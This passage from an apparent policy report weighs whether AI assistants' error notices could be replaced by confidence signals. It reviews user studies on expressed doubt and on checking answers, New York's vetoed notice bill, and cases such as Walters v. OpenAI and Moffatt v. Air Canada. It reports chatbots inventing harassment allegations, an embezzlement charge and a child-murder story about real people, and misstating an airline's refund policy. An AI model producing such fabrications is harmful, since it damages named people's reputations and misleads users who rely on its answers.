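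Scores that performed very well overall did much worse on this test. For Marin 8B on the *Jeopardy!* questions, the agreement method's AUROC fell from 0.886 on all questions to 0.760 on those where the answer had changed between right and wrong. An estimator trained on the later versions reached 0.825, so part of the loss was avoidable, but doing so required newly graded answers from the updated model. Training on several versions at once also helped.

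These were unfinished research models, and an update to a commercial assistant may change less of what it gets right. But companies update their assistants often, without always changing the name, as with the versions of GPT-4o in the study of medical disclaimers. A company that removed its notice because one version had reliable confidence scores would have to test the next version before releasing it. The test would have to include enough questions whose answers had changed, because a good overall average could hide a failure on those questions.

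## How people respond to confidence shown answer by answer

Even a score that separates an assistant's right answers from its wrong ones fairly well protects users only if they see it, interpret it correctly and act differently because of it. Experiments on these steps show that people fail to use much of the information such a score provides.

### What people infer from an ordinary answer

Without a confidence signal, people have to judge an answer by how it is written. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's uncertainty readers pick up. In their first experiment, 122 Americans saw questions that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o had answered, along with the model's explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers also calculated the model's confidence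 from its token probabilities, which participants never saw.

The models' scores separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.78. People reading the explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, and they overestimated the reliability of the answers on the multiple-choice questions. The scores therefore contained useful information about errors that the explanations did not convey. The researchers had picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50 to 63 percent of them, and everyday users would see fewer wrong answers.

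A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest replies gave only the answer and a phrase about how sure the model was. People believed longer replies more but were no better at spotting errors in them, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest replies. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that preference training may make this worse, because people tend to prefer long, detailed answers.

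Other experiments also found that explanations can persuade people without helping them judge whether an answer is right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), an AI was right half the time. People who saw only its solutions judged 57 percent of them correct, and 47 percent of the solutions they accepted were wrong. People accepted more solutions when they also saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. Explanations that gave points for and against an answer led to the least misplaced trust.

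Noticing flaws in an explanation can help people avoid relying on a wrong answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with 308 participants in which explanations generally made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies or when sources were provided.

### Putting doubt into words

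The simplest confidence signal is a phrase such as "I'm not sure." People respond to such phrases, and small changes in wording can greatly change how they respond. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that opened with different phrases.

| Opening phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
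| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments for each phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be noise, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is not. A company that used "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" interchangeably could unintentionally send users quite different signals.

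In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models word each explanation as not sure, somewhat sure or sure. Readers were more confident in an answer when its explanation sounded surer. The researchers then simulated an honest assistant by keeping only the cases where the wording matched the model's real confidence. In those cases, readers' confidence was better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

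But participants' own answers did not improve. In the multiple-choice part of the study, they also answered each question using the model's reply and their own knowledge. They chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. Participants could know that an answer was doubtful without knowing which of the other three options was correct.

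UC Irvine (2025) said the study showed how models could help users "better distinguish fact from fiction." That fairly describes the participants' estimates, but the announcement does not mention that their final answers were no more accurate. A company that measured only whether users could judge its assistant's reliability would have considered this signal a success.

### Medical answers that began with doubt

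Expressions of doubt helped people more when they could look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers, with links, from a fictional AI search engine. The answers were based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot, and half were wrong.

One group saw the answers with no sign of doubt. In two other groups, half the answers began with an expression of doubt, written in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The last group saw no AI answers, so its agreement figure measures how often people reached the AI's answer on their own.

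| What people saw | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Expressing doubt in the first person significantly reduced people's agreement with the system's answers and raised their accuracy by about nine percentage points. Impersonal wording had smaller effects that could be due to chance. People who saw first-person doubt were also less keen to use the system again, which gives a company a commercial reason to prefer the impersonal wording.

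Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the phrases gave no information about which answers were wrong. The phrases still improved people's answers, although an informative signal had not done so in Steyvers and colleagues' simulation. One likely reason is that Kim and colleagues' participants could act on their doubts. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34 percent of the answers that expressed doubt and 23 percent of the others. The AI was also wrong so often that almost anything that made people rely on it less would have helped, and participants without the AI did best.

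An exploratory analysis separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong.

| Share of people who answered correctly | AI right, no doubt | AI right, doubt | AI wrong, no doubt | AI wrong, doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |
| Group that never saw doubt | 88.5% | – | 33.0% | – |

First-person doubt lowered people's accuracy by 3 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 when the AI was wrong. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, it helps on balance only when more than about 26 percent of the doubtful answers are wrong. For impersonal doubt, the threshold is about 43 percent. In the imaginary checking system from the section on Chrome, about 45 percent of the marked answers were wrong, which is well above the first threshold and barely above the second.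 The estimates behind these thresholds are imprecise, but an assistant that is usually right clearly should not express doubt at random.

People in the study said 64 to 72 percent of the time that they had based their answer on reading the linked sources, but they clicked a link only 31 to 35 percent of the time. Some had apparently read only the titles of the links. A company that measured checking by asking its users could therefore get a figure twice as high as the real one.

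### Labels, percentages and the chance of rain

A company could also display confidence outside the text, as a label or a percentage. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from the University of Copenhagen and Meta, began with interviews of eight young Americans who used chatbots. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a percentage would mean. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or as how closely the answer followed its source. Several switched between meanings in the same interview.

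One interviewee thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." People made the same kind of mistake with Chrome's padlock, taking a narrow technical signal as a general assurance.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 people, who saw a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, another confidence or source indicator, or nothing. The indicators had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy the answer seemed, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Users of a real assistant often never find out, so for them the effects may persist. People were skeptical of the medical answers whichever indicator they saw. The experiment measured impressions, so it does not show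 whether the indicators would have helped anyone make a better decision.

American forecasters have given the public a familiar confidence signal, the percentage chance of rain, since the 1960s. Anyone can check the figures by counting how often it rains after a forecast of 30 percent, and over many such forecasts it rains about 30 percent of the time. Yet when Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities in 2005 what a 30 percent chance of rain meant, New York was the only city where a majority gave the standard meaning. Many of the Europeans thought it would rain for 30 percent of the day or over 30 percent of the area. Some of Warren and colleagues' interviewees made a similar mistake, thinking a percentage described how much of an answer was true.

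People can use a rain forecast without understanding it perfectly, because they see the result the next day and know to carry an umbrella when the number is high. Someone who reads "70 percent" beside a legal answer may never learn whether it was right, and has no similarly simple precaution to take.

### Some people check everything and others check nothing

A confidence signal should lead people to check doubtful answers more than safe ones. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that many people do not decide answer by answer whether to check. The researchers gave 199 people six factual questions with a chatbot's answer to each, and told them they could use other sources. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three. A browser extension recorded which pages people opened, so the results do not rely on participants' own reports of what they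 checked.

Of the 199 participants, 82 opened websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look at such sites. Whether the chatbot's answer was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked it. People checked more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, so some were trying to choose which answers to check, but they had little information to base that choice on.

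The researchers call this existing trust, but they measured it after the questions, so using the chatbot may have affected it. The chatbot also didn't show how confident it was in its answers. The study therefore shows how people check answers when nothing on the screen helps them tell right from wrong, as is the case with a standing notice.

A good signal could show the 82 constant checkers which checks to skip. For the 63 who never looked at an outside site, it would have to change their habit of not checking. Making checks easy was not enough, since every question page already had a button that opened Google results for that question.

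Opening ordinary websites to check the chatbot did not predict more correct answers, but consulting other AI tools did. The researchers deliberately chose questions with confusing search results, so ordinary searches may work better on simpler facts. People also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm and used emojis, so a cheerful style could partly offset the benefit of a confidence signal.

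### Telling people where a system tends to fail

A company could warn people about the types of question its assistant handles badly, as a middle course between a notice on every answer and a score for each one. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested such warnings with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. Some people worked alone, some saw an AI's suggestions, and some saw the suggestions plus a short description when an item belonged to a type the AI often got wrong. For example, they might read that the model was 20 percent accurate for that type of item.

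Each person judged 30 items. The AI's suggestions, which the researchers had fixed in advance, were right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items but only 3 of the 10 items from its weak areas. On the reviews and the birds, people who saw the descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working alone, but not on the satellite images, which people already classified well. Adding the descriptions to the AI's suggestions did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any task. Each group had only about 25 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

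The warnings helped most clearly with two kinds of woodpecker that the AI confused. People could tell them apart without help, did worse when they saw the AI's suggestions, and recovered when the description warned them. The warnings did not help with the types of hotel review on which the AI was weak, probably because people who knew the AI was unreliable still could not tell whether a review was fake. Steyvers and colleagues' participants faced the same obstacle.

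An assistant could use such descriptions for topics where it does badly in tests, such as citations to minor court cases. They do not require a reliable score for each answer, but the company has to find the weak areas and update the list as the model changes. Like the messages Willison proposed in 2023, a description would also be the same for right and wrong answers on the same topic.

Cabrera and colleagues also noticed that people seemed to rely more on the AI for items with no description. This helped because the AI was right on 95 percent of those items, but it would have been harmful if the researchers had missed one of the AI's weak areas.

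### What a missing mark seems to mean

Marking some answers as doubtful may make the rest look verified. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. They showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines and asked how accurate each one was. For some participants, half of the false headlines were tagged as disputed by fact-checkers. Compared with a control group that saw no tags, these participants believed the tagged headlines a little less and the untagged headlines, including the false ones, more.

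This is a reasonable inference. Suppose a share p of an assistant's answers are right, and a checking system marks a share d of the wrong answers and a share f of the right ones. Then:

share of unmarked answers that are right = p(1 − f) ÷ [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d)]

If 95 percent of answers are right and the system marks 80 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the right ones, then 98.9 percent of the unmarked answers are right. Users should therefore trust an unmarked answer more than they would with no marking at all, but they risk overestimating how many errors the system catches. If it catches only 20 percent, perhaps because the questions are on an unfamiliar topic, the error rate among unmarked answers is 4.2 percent instead of 1.1 percent, even though those answers look the same to users.

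In a second study, Pennycook and colleagues asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. Tagging some of the false headlines "FALSE" again made people more willing to share the untagged ones. When the researchers tried to remedy this by also tagging some of the true headlines "TRUE," the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. Far fewer people now thought someone had verified the untagged headlines.

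The medical experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closest to testing whether doubt on some AI answers makes the others look verified, although they did not design it for this purpose. On wrong answers shown without doubt, people who saw doubt on other answers did no worse than the comparison group, which never saw any. In the impersonal group, 32.8 percent answered these questions correctly, almost the same as the 33.0 percent in the comparison group. In the first-person group, 43.6 percent did, which suggests that doubt about some answers made people warier of all of them.

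This is encouraging but far from conclusive. The system expressed doubt about half its answers, so people had good reason to be wary of the rest. An accurate assistant would mark only a few, and after weeks of seeing mostly unmarked answers, users might well assume that an unmarked answer is safe to trust. One participant in the first-person group already did something similar, saying that if the AI seemed confident, "I assumed he was correct most of the time." A proper test would show people the same wrong, unmarked answers in an assistant that marks others and in one that marks none, while keeping marks as rare as they would be in the real product.

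### Google's double-check button

Google's double-check feature uses something like the "TRUE" and "FALSE" tags. Google introduced it in its chatbot Bard in September 2023 and kept it when Bard became Gemini the next year. The feature turns statements green if they match web content, and orange if they may conflict with it or if Google finds nothing relevant. It leaves the rest plain, either because Google lacks enough information to assess them or because they make no factual claim.

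When both colors are on the screen, an uncolored sentence should look unchecked, as the untagged headlines did once other headlines were tagged "TRUE." But users have to know that uncolored text means unchecked.

People may also mistake the appearance of evidence for proof. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) gave people chatbot answers with no citations, one or five. Citations increased trust even when they were chosen at random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though they may have checked because they were already suspicious. A user who sees green and does not open the source could be making the same mistake as those who trusted the random citations.

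The bigger weakness is that the user has to ask for the check. People who believe a false answer have no reason to click, so the feature mainly offers a quick way to investigate to those who already have doubts. Yazan and colleagues' search button had the same limitation, and many of their participants never looked at an outside website. Google does not appear to have published how many people use double-check or whether they catch more errors, so the fact that it has kept the feature is not evidence that double-check could replace a standing notice.

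### What a signal has to improve

Before the company replaces the notice with a confidence signal, it should show that the signal helps people make better final decisions. They should act on fewer wrong answers without rejecting so many right ones that they end up worse off. Good calibration makes this possible but does not guarantee it, as the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study showed.

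Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and the notice leads people to check one answer in ten at random. If checking a wrong answer always reveals the error, they catch five wrong answers and miss 45. The company then replaces the notice with the checking system described above, which marks 40 of the wrong answers and about 48 of the right ones, and people stop checking unmarked answers. If they check half of the marked answers, they catch 20 errors and miss 30, with about 44 checks instead of 100. If they check only a tenth of the marked answers, they catch four errors and miss 46, one more than with the notice.

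The signal is equally accurate in both cases. The outcome depends on whether people check at least one marked answer in eight, which no test of the model can show. Researchers also need to compare the signal with the notice itself, since a signal that works better than no warning might still work worse than the notice it replaces. Bo, Wan and Anderson's LSAT experiment made this comparison. People followed wrong advice somewhat less often with highlighted words than with a disclaimer, but they also followed right advice much less often.

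The company would need to report the unmarked wrong answers separately, because removing the notice removes their only warning. The example has just ten of these, but if one concerns a drug dose, it could matter more than all the errors that people caught.

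## The New York notice bill, its veto, and liability for wrong answers

Whether a notice stays on the screen depends only partly on evidence about users. A legislature can order companies to display one, and a company may keep one because it could help in court, even if it changes nobody's behavior. In 2026 New York came close to requiring such notices.

### False accusations against lawmakers

In April 2024 a tipster sent the news outlet City & State a screenshot of Meta AI, the chatbot in Facebook Messenger, describing a made-up sexual harassment case against a New York lawmaker. City & State's *Meta AI falsely claims lawmakers were accused of sexual harassment* (2024) reports that its journalists then entered the names of more than a dozen lawmakers with the words "sexual harassment." For most of them, the chatbot invented allegations, investigations and punishments. When the journalists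 asked directly whether someone had been accused, the chatbot often replied correctly that it could find nothing.

New York Attorney General Letitia James got similar results, including citations to nonexistent news articles, and demanded an explanation from Meta. According to City & State's *State AG demands answers about Meta AI chatbot's false accusations* (2024), the company apologized and said it already told users that responses "may be inaccurate or inappropriate."

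That May, two of the lawmakers Meta AI had made false statements about, state senator Kristen Gonzalez and assembly member Clyde Vanel, introduced a bill that would have required companies to tell users that a chatbot's results "may be inaccurate and/or inappropriate." Although Meta AI's errors prompted the bill, it would have required little change from Meta, which said it was already giving users almost exactly that warning.

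Vanel had better evidence about the rest of the industry. City & State's *Bill to add AI disclaimers appears ready to pass this session* (2024) reported that his office tried eight common chatbots and found that only half warned users consistently. He said he wanted developers to build smarter systems, but also wanted people "to understand that they're not perfect." A notice could help readers understand that, but it would do less for the people in the false stories, who might never find out what a chatbot had said about them.

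### From "warning" to "notice"

The 2024 bill passed the Senate but ran out of time in the Assembly. The sponsors introduced a new bill in January 2025, and the Senate approved it 60 to 1 in March, according to Byte Back's *Analyzing New York's Generative AI Warnings Bill* (2025). Lawmakers then amended the Assembly version, A3411, twice. The second amendment, in June 2025, produced the final text, A3411B.

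| | Version of January 2025 | Version that passed |
|---|---|---|
| What the screen must display | A "warning" | A "notice" |
| What it tells users | Outputs may be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate" | Outputs "may be inaccurate" |
| How it appears | Conspicuously, and in a way likely to "consistently apprise the user" | "Clearly and conspicuously" |
| Maximum penalty | $25 per user or $100,000 a year, whichever is less | $1,000 per violation, with each user counted separately |

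The final version required a milder message but allowed a much larger penalty. Under the earlier version, a company that left out the warning could owe at most $100,000 a year. A company that failed to show the final version's notice to 10,000 people could in theory owe $10 million.

The main requirement in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) is one sentence long and does not specify the notice's size, position or timing. ChatGPT's line below the text box would probably have met it. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, would have had to change because its warning was in the terms of service, not on the screen where people type.

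The Assembly passed the bill on 28 January 2026 and the Senate on 9 March. David Stauss, a lawyer who follows state technology laws, said in Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers pass chatbot disclosure requirement* that it would probably be the first law of its kind in the United States.

The bill had no accuracy threshold or expiry date that would end the notice requirement, and it gave no agency the power to exempt an assistant that had become reliable enough. The FDA can agree to remove a drug's boxed warning when new evidence arrives, but New York's notice would have been more like the saccharin label, which stayed until Congress repealed the requirement.

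### What the trade groups said

Several trade groups asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill. In August the American Fintech Council's *NY* (2026) objected to a "one-size-fits-all notice" that would treat a general chatbot and a bank's scheduling tool alike. It also argued that people who saw the notice constantly would learn to ignore it, and that those who heeded it might distrust correct information about their own accounts. Either could happen, but the argument leaves out people who heed the notice selectively and check only the answers that matter most to them. The trials of AI notices are too few and too small to show how common each response is.

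The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) made a similar argument about "alert fatigue," writing that constant repetition makes people more likely to ignore a warning completely. It cited research on cookie banners and hospital equipment alarms. Experiments with security alerts support the general point about repetition, but unlike a line below a text box, cookie banners and hospital alarms interrupt people.

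CCIA's letter also objected in part to an outdated version of the bill. It quotes the words "warning," "inappropriate" and "consistently apprise," which lawmakers had removed from the requirement more than a year earlier. It complained that a voice assistant might have to read out a warning before every reply, an objection based on the deleted word "consistently." The final text left more room to avoid fatigue, perhaps by showing the notice only at the start of a conversation. But it still did not explain how a voice assistant could "display" anything, as the American Fintech Council pointed out.

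The Business Council's *S934-A (Gonzalez) / A3411-B (Vanel)*, a memo from a New York employers' group, makes the most convincing objection to the bill's scope. The requirement covered every generative AI system, including image generators, fiction-writing tools and software that only a company's own staff use. A picture of a dragon cannot be inaccurate in the way a drug dose can, and people who see the same notice under both have less reason to take it seriously under the drug dose.

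### Hochul's veto

Hochul vetoed the bill on 20 November 2026. It was one of 21 bills she rejected from a batch of 61, according to Clark (2026) in *Full list*. In *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, Campbell (2026) quotes her as supporting "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI" but objecting to an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that ignored context. She said the bill would have covered artistic and expressive content not intended to be factual, which might violate constitutional free speech protections.

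These are reasons to write a narrower bill, but they don't show that a notice is useless on an assistant that answers factual questions. Hochul's published reasons also include no standard for when such a notice would become unnecessary. Vanel said he had tried to make the wording flexible enough for different platforms. He told Campbell, "If we're disagreeing on the how, I can talk to the governor about that," and said he hoped to negotiate a compromise in 2027.

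### When a state can require a company to disclose something

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people and companies say things. When a law requires specific speech, courts usually make the state prove that the law serves a compelling interest and goes no further than necessary. Few laws pass this test, called strict scrutiny.

The Supreme Court created an easier test for some commercial disclosures in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. A state can require a business to give customers "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its own services. The requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

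In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court declined to apply this easier test to California's requirement that licensed pregnancy clinics post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. The Court reasoned that the notice was about services the clinics did not provide and concerned a controversial subject. California had also required unlicensed clinics to state that they had no license. The Court rejected that requirement too, because the state had shown only a hypothetical harm and the notice could drown out a clinic's own message.

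A notice on ChatGPT would have a good chance of passing the easier test. The notice is one line about OpenAI's own product, and OpenAI already displays it voluntarily. The false stories about lawmakers show that the problem is real. The case for a notice is weaker for a tool that writes novels, because the state would have to explain what deception it was preventing. Companies could also argue that an assistant's screen is not the kind of commercial speech that *Zauderer* covers.

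CCIA described the law as much stricter than this, claiming that courts allow compulsory warning labels only when the science is "absolute and incontrovertible," as with cigarettes. A recent New York case suggests otherwise. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026), a federal district court upheld the state's requirement that sellers tell customers when an algorithm uses personal data to set individual prices, although an appeal was pending in March 2026.

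Under *Zauderer*, the state does not have to run a trial showing that a disclosure changes behavior. But good evidence that an error notice had no effect would help a company argue that the requirement was unjustified, particularly if the notice also discouraged people from relying on correct answers.

### How warnings helped OpenAI in court

Many companies that make AI assistants display an error notice though no law requires it. *Walters v. OpenAI* helps explain why they might continue even if the notice had no effect on users.

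In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun rights group. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from the group. Riehl was suspicious, found within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for the company without a trial.

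The court gave three separate reasons, and the warnings contributed to two of them. First, it held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact, partly because he had seen "repeated disclaimers" about mistakes. Second, it found that OpenAI was not at fault. When it considered whether OpenAI had acted with actual malice, meaning that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, the court credited OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and warn users about them. Third, Walters could recover no damages, and he admitted that he had suffered no actual harm.

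It is hard to tell how much the standing notice contributed. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* points out that ChatGPT had also told him it could not open the document and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. These warnings about the particular answer gave him a much better reason to doubt it than a general notice would have. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thought the case was so weak that it offers only limited lessons. But he noted that if disclaimers like OpenAI's are enough to defeat a defamation claim, there is little point in bringing such claims.

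The court's reasonable user also checks answers more than many real users do. The court wrote that someone like Riehl would not have believed the accusation "without attempting to verify it." In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, nearly a third of participants opened no outside website to check a chatbot's answers. A court can count a warning in a company's favor without asking how many people act on it.

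This gives a company a strong reason to keep the notice. It costs almost nothing to display, and proving that a warning was on the screen is easier than proving what a particular user knew. If the company removed the notice and a wrong answer then harmed someone, that person's lawyer would ask why. Keeping the notice is therefore not evidence that the company thinks it protects users.

The legal value of the notice may decline, however. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, suggests that as assistants become more accurate and more trusted, courts may find it harder to say that no reasonable user would take an answer as fact, even with a disclaimer. In a harder case, a California business owner sued OpenAI in July 2026 after relying on ChatGPT for confidentiality agreements that turned out to be defective, according to Daily Journal's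 *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026). Unlike Riehl, who disbelieved the answer he got, this user claims to have acted on it.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A Canadian tribunal took a different view of who should check a chatbot's answers. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could travel first and apply for the discount within 90 days. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Air Canada refused the refund.

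In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on a page the chatbot linked to. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

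The decision doesn't mention any error notice, so it doesn't show whether one would have protected Air Canada from liability. The airline might have argued that a notice made it unreasonable to rely on the chatbot. The tribunal's comment about double-checking suggests that this argument would have been difficult to make, since a "please double-check" notice tells customers to do what the tribunal thought they should not have to do. Small claims decisions like this one do not bind other courts.

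The claims also differed. Walters had to show that a false statement had damaged his reputation with a reader, and the reader didn't believe it. Moffatt had to show reasonable reliance on a company's description of its own policy, and had bought tickets because of it. A general notice is probably more useful to a company whose assistant answers questions on any subject than to one whose chatbot explains the company's own prices and rules. The American Fintech Council wanted any future New York bill to exempt ordinary customer service tools, which would include chatbots like Air Canada's. That exemption makes some sense if the business is liable for the answers anyway.

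### Data protection and product liability in Europe

European data protection law gives companies less reason to rely on a notice. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was and read that he had murdered two of his children. The invented story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority, arguing that OpenAI had violated the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requirement that personal data be accurate.

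noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) rejects the idea that ChatGPT's notice solves the problem. Kleanthi Sardeli, one of its lawyers, said that a company cannot escape the law by posting a disclaimer that admits to breaking it. The formal complaint by noyb (2025) goes further and treats OpenAI's statement that output may be inaccurate as an admission that it cannot meet the rule.

This is one side's argument in a dispute, but the European Data Protection Board's taskforce on ChatGPT had similarly concluded in 2024 that telling users about the limits of the output was useful but not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. OpenAI's best reply is probably that the GDPR requires "every reasonable step" to correct inaccurate data, not perfection. Either way, a notice is addressed to the person reading the answer rather than the person it is about, whom the accuracy rule protects.

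The European Union's new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. To claim compensation for injury, property damage or loss of data, people will have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

A court deciding whether a product was defective has to consider how the company presented it, including any warnings. But the directive's preamble states that warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and companies cannot use their terms of service to exclude liability. An assistant's notice might therefore help a company a little, but it could not be the whole defense.

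The directive would not have helped Moffatt or Holmen, because it does not cover purely financial loss or damage to reputation. It is unclear how it applies to wrong answers that injure people. Under the preamble, information is not a product, so a court would have to decide whether a false drug dose was a defect in the software or bad information, like a misprint in a book.

### Risks that everyone already knows

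Under US product liability law, a company generally has no duty to warn people about a danger that is obvious or widely known, such as the risk of being cut by a knife. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, explains that people already know about such risks, so a warning adds little safety. It also cautions that needless warnings can make people pay less attention to necessary ones.

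If everyone knew that AI assistants make mistakes, a company could use this rule to argue that removing its notice would not expose it to failure-to-warn claims. The argument has several weaknesses. Courts have not settled when a chatbot counts as a product, and a well-known danger can still make a product's design defective. Users would also need to know about the specific danger that hurt them, and someone may know that chatbots get dates wrong without knowing that they invent court cases.

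Surveys do not show that the risk is universally known. In research the BBC published in 2025, just over a third of British adults said they trusted AI to summarize news accurately, as did almost half of those under 35. In a 47-country study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG in 2025, 66 percent of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy.

Neither result settles the legal question, because a person can trust AI summaries and still know that some are wrong, and an employee may skip a check to meet a deadline. A more useful survey would ask an assistant's users whether it could invent a source or recommend a dangerous dose, and how often they thought it did. It would also include people who had never seen the notice, since regular users may have learned about the errors from it.

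### What the law now requires

After Hochul's veto, no US state appears to have a general law requiring AI assistants to display an error notice. A law that requires companies to disclose their use of AI may not require them to say that the AI can make mistakes. For example, the Colorado provision that the Business Council recommended only requires companies to tell consumers that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

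Italy comes closest to requiring an error notice, through commitments its competition authority accepted from DeepSeek, Mistral and NOVA AI. DeepSeek already had a notice that its replies were "for reference only," according to Mondaq's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*, but the authority considered the company's information about false output insufficient.

PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) reports that the authority fined none of the three companies but made their commitments binding. Other companies have made no such commitments, but one that removed its notice in Italy could face an investigation under the ordinary ban on unfair commercial practices. ECC-Net Italia's *Artificial Intelligence* gives that ban as the basis of the DeepSeek case.

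## How much testing a removal would need

A company can start by estimating how many errors its notice catches:

errors caught = answers × error rate × added checking × share of checks that succeed

Added checking is the extra share of answers that people check because of the notice. As an invented example, suppose an assistant gives a million answers and 2 percent are wrong. The notice raises checking by half a percentage point, and people who check a wrong answer find the error 60 percent of the time. They make 5,000 extra checks, but only about 100 of those fall on wrong answers because the notice does not identify which answers are wrong. People therefore catch about 60 more of the 20,000 errors.

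Now suppose the company tries a confidence signal that flags 10 percent of answers, and those answers contain 70 percent of the errors. If people spend the same 5,000 extra checks on flagged answers, they catch 420 errors. But they may also check fewer of the unflagged answers. If that share falls from 5 percent to 3 percent, they miss 72 errors they would have caught.

| | Change in checks | Change in errors caught |
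|---|---|---|
| Notice, extra checks spread at random | +5,000 | +60 |
| Signal, extra checks on flagged answers | +5,000 | +420 |
| Signal, less checking of unflagged answers | −18,000 | −72 |

With the signal, people would catch a net 348 more errors than with the notice. The signal would still match the notice if people made only about 1,600 extra checks on the 100,000 flagged answers. Its assumed accuracy is realistic, since it corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.81, within the range that Yona and colleagues found for factual questions.

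But the calculation treats every error as equally harmful. If the 72 missed errors were, on average, more than five times as harmful as the others, people would be worse off with the signal than with the notice. The company therefore needs separate evidence about serious errors.

### What a clean test can prove

To show with 95 percent confidence that serious errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers, a company needs to grade about 30,000 answers and find no serious errors. This follows from what statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of finding none in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives about 3 ÷ n, which is 1 in 10,000 when n is 30,000.

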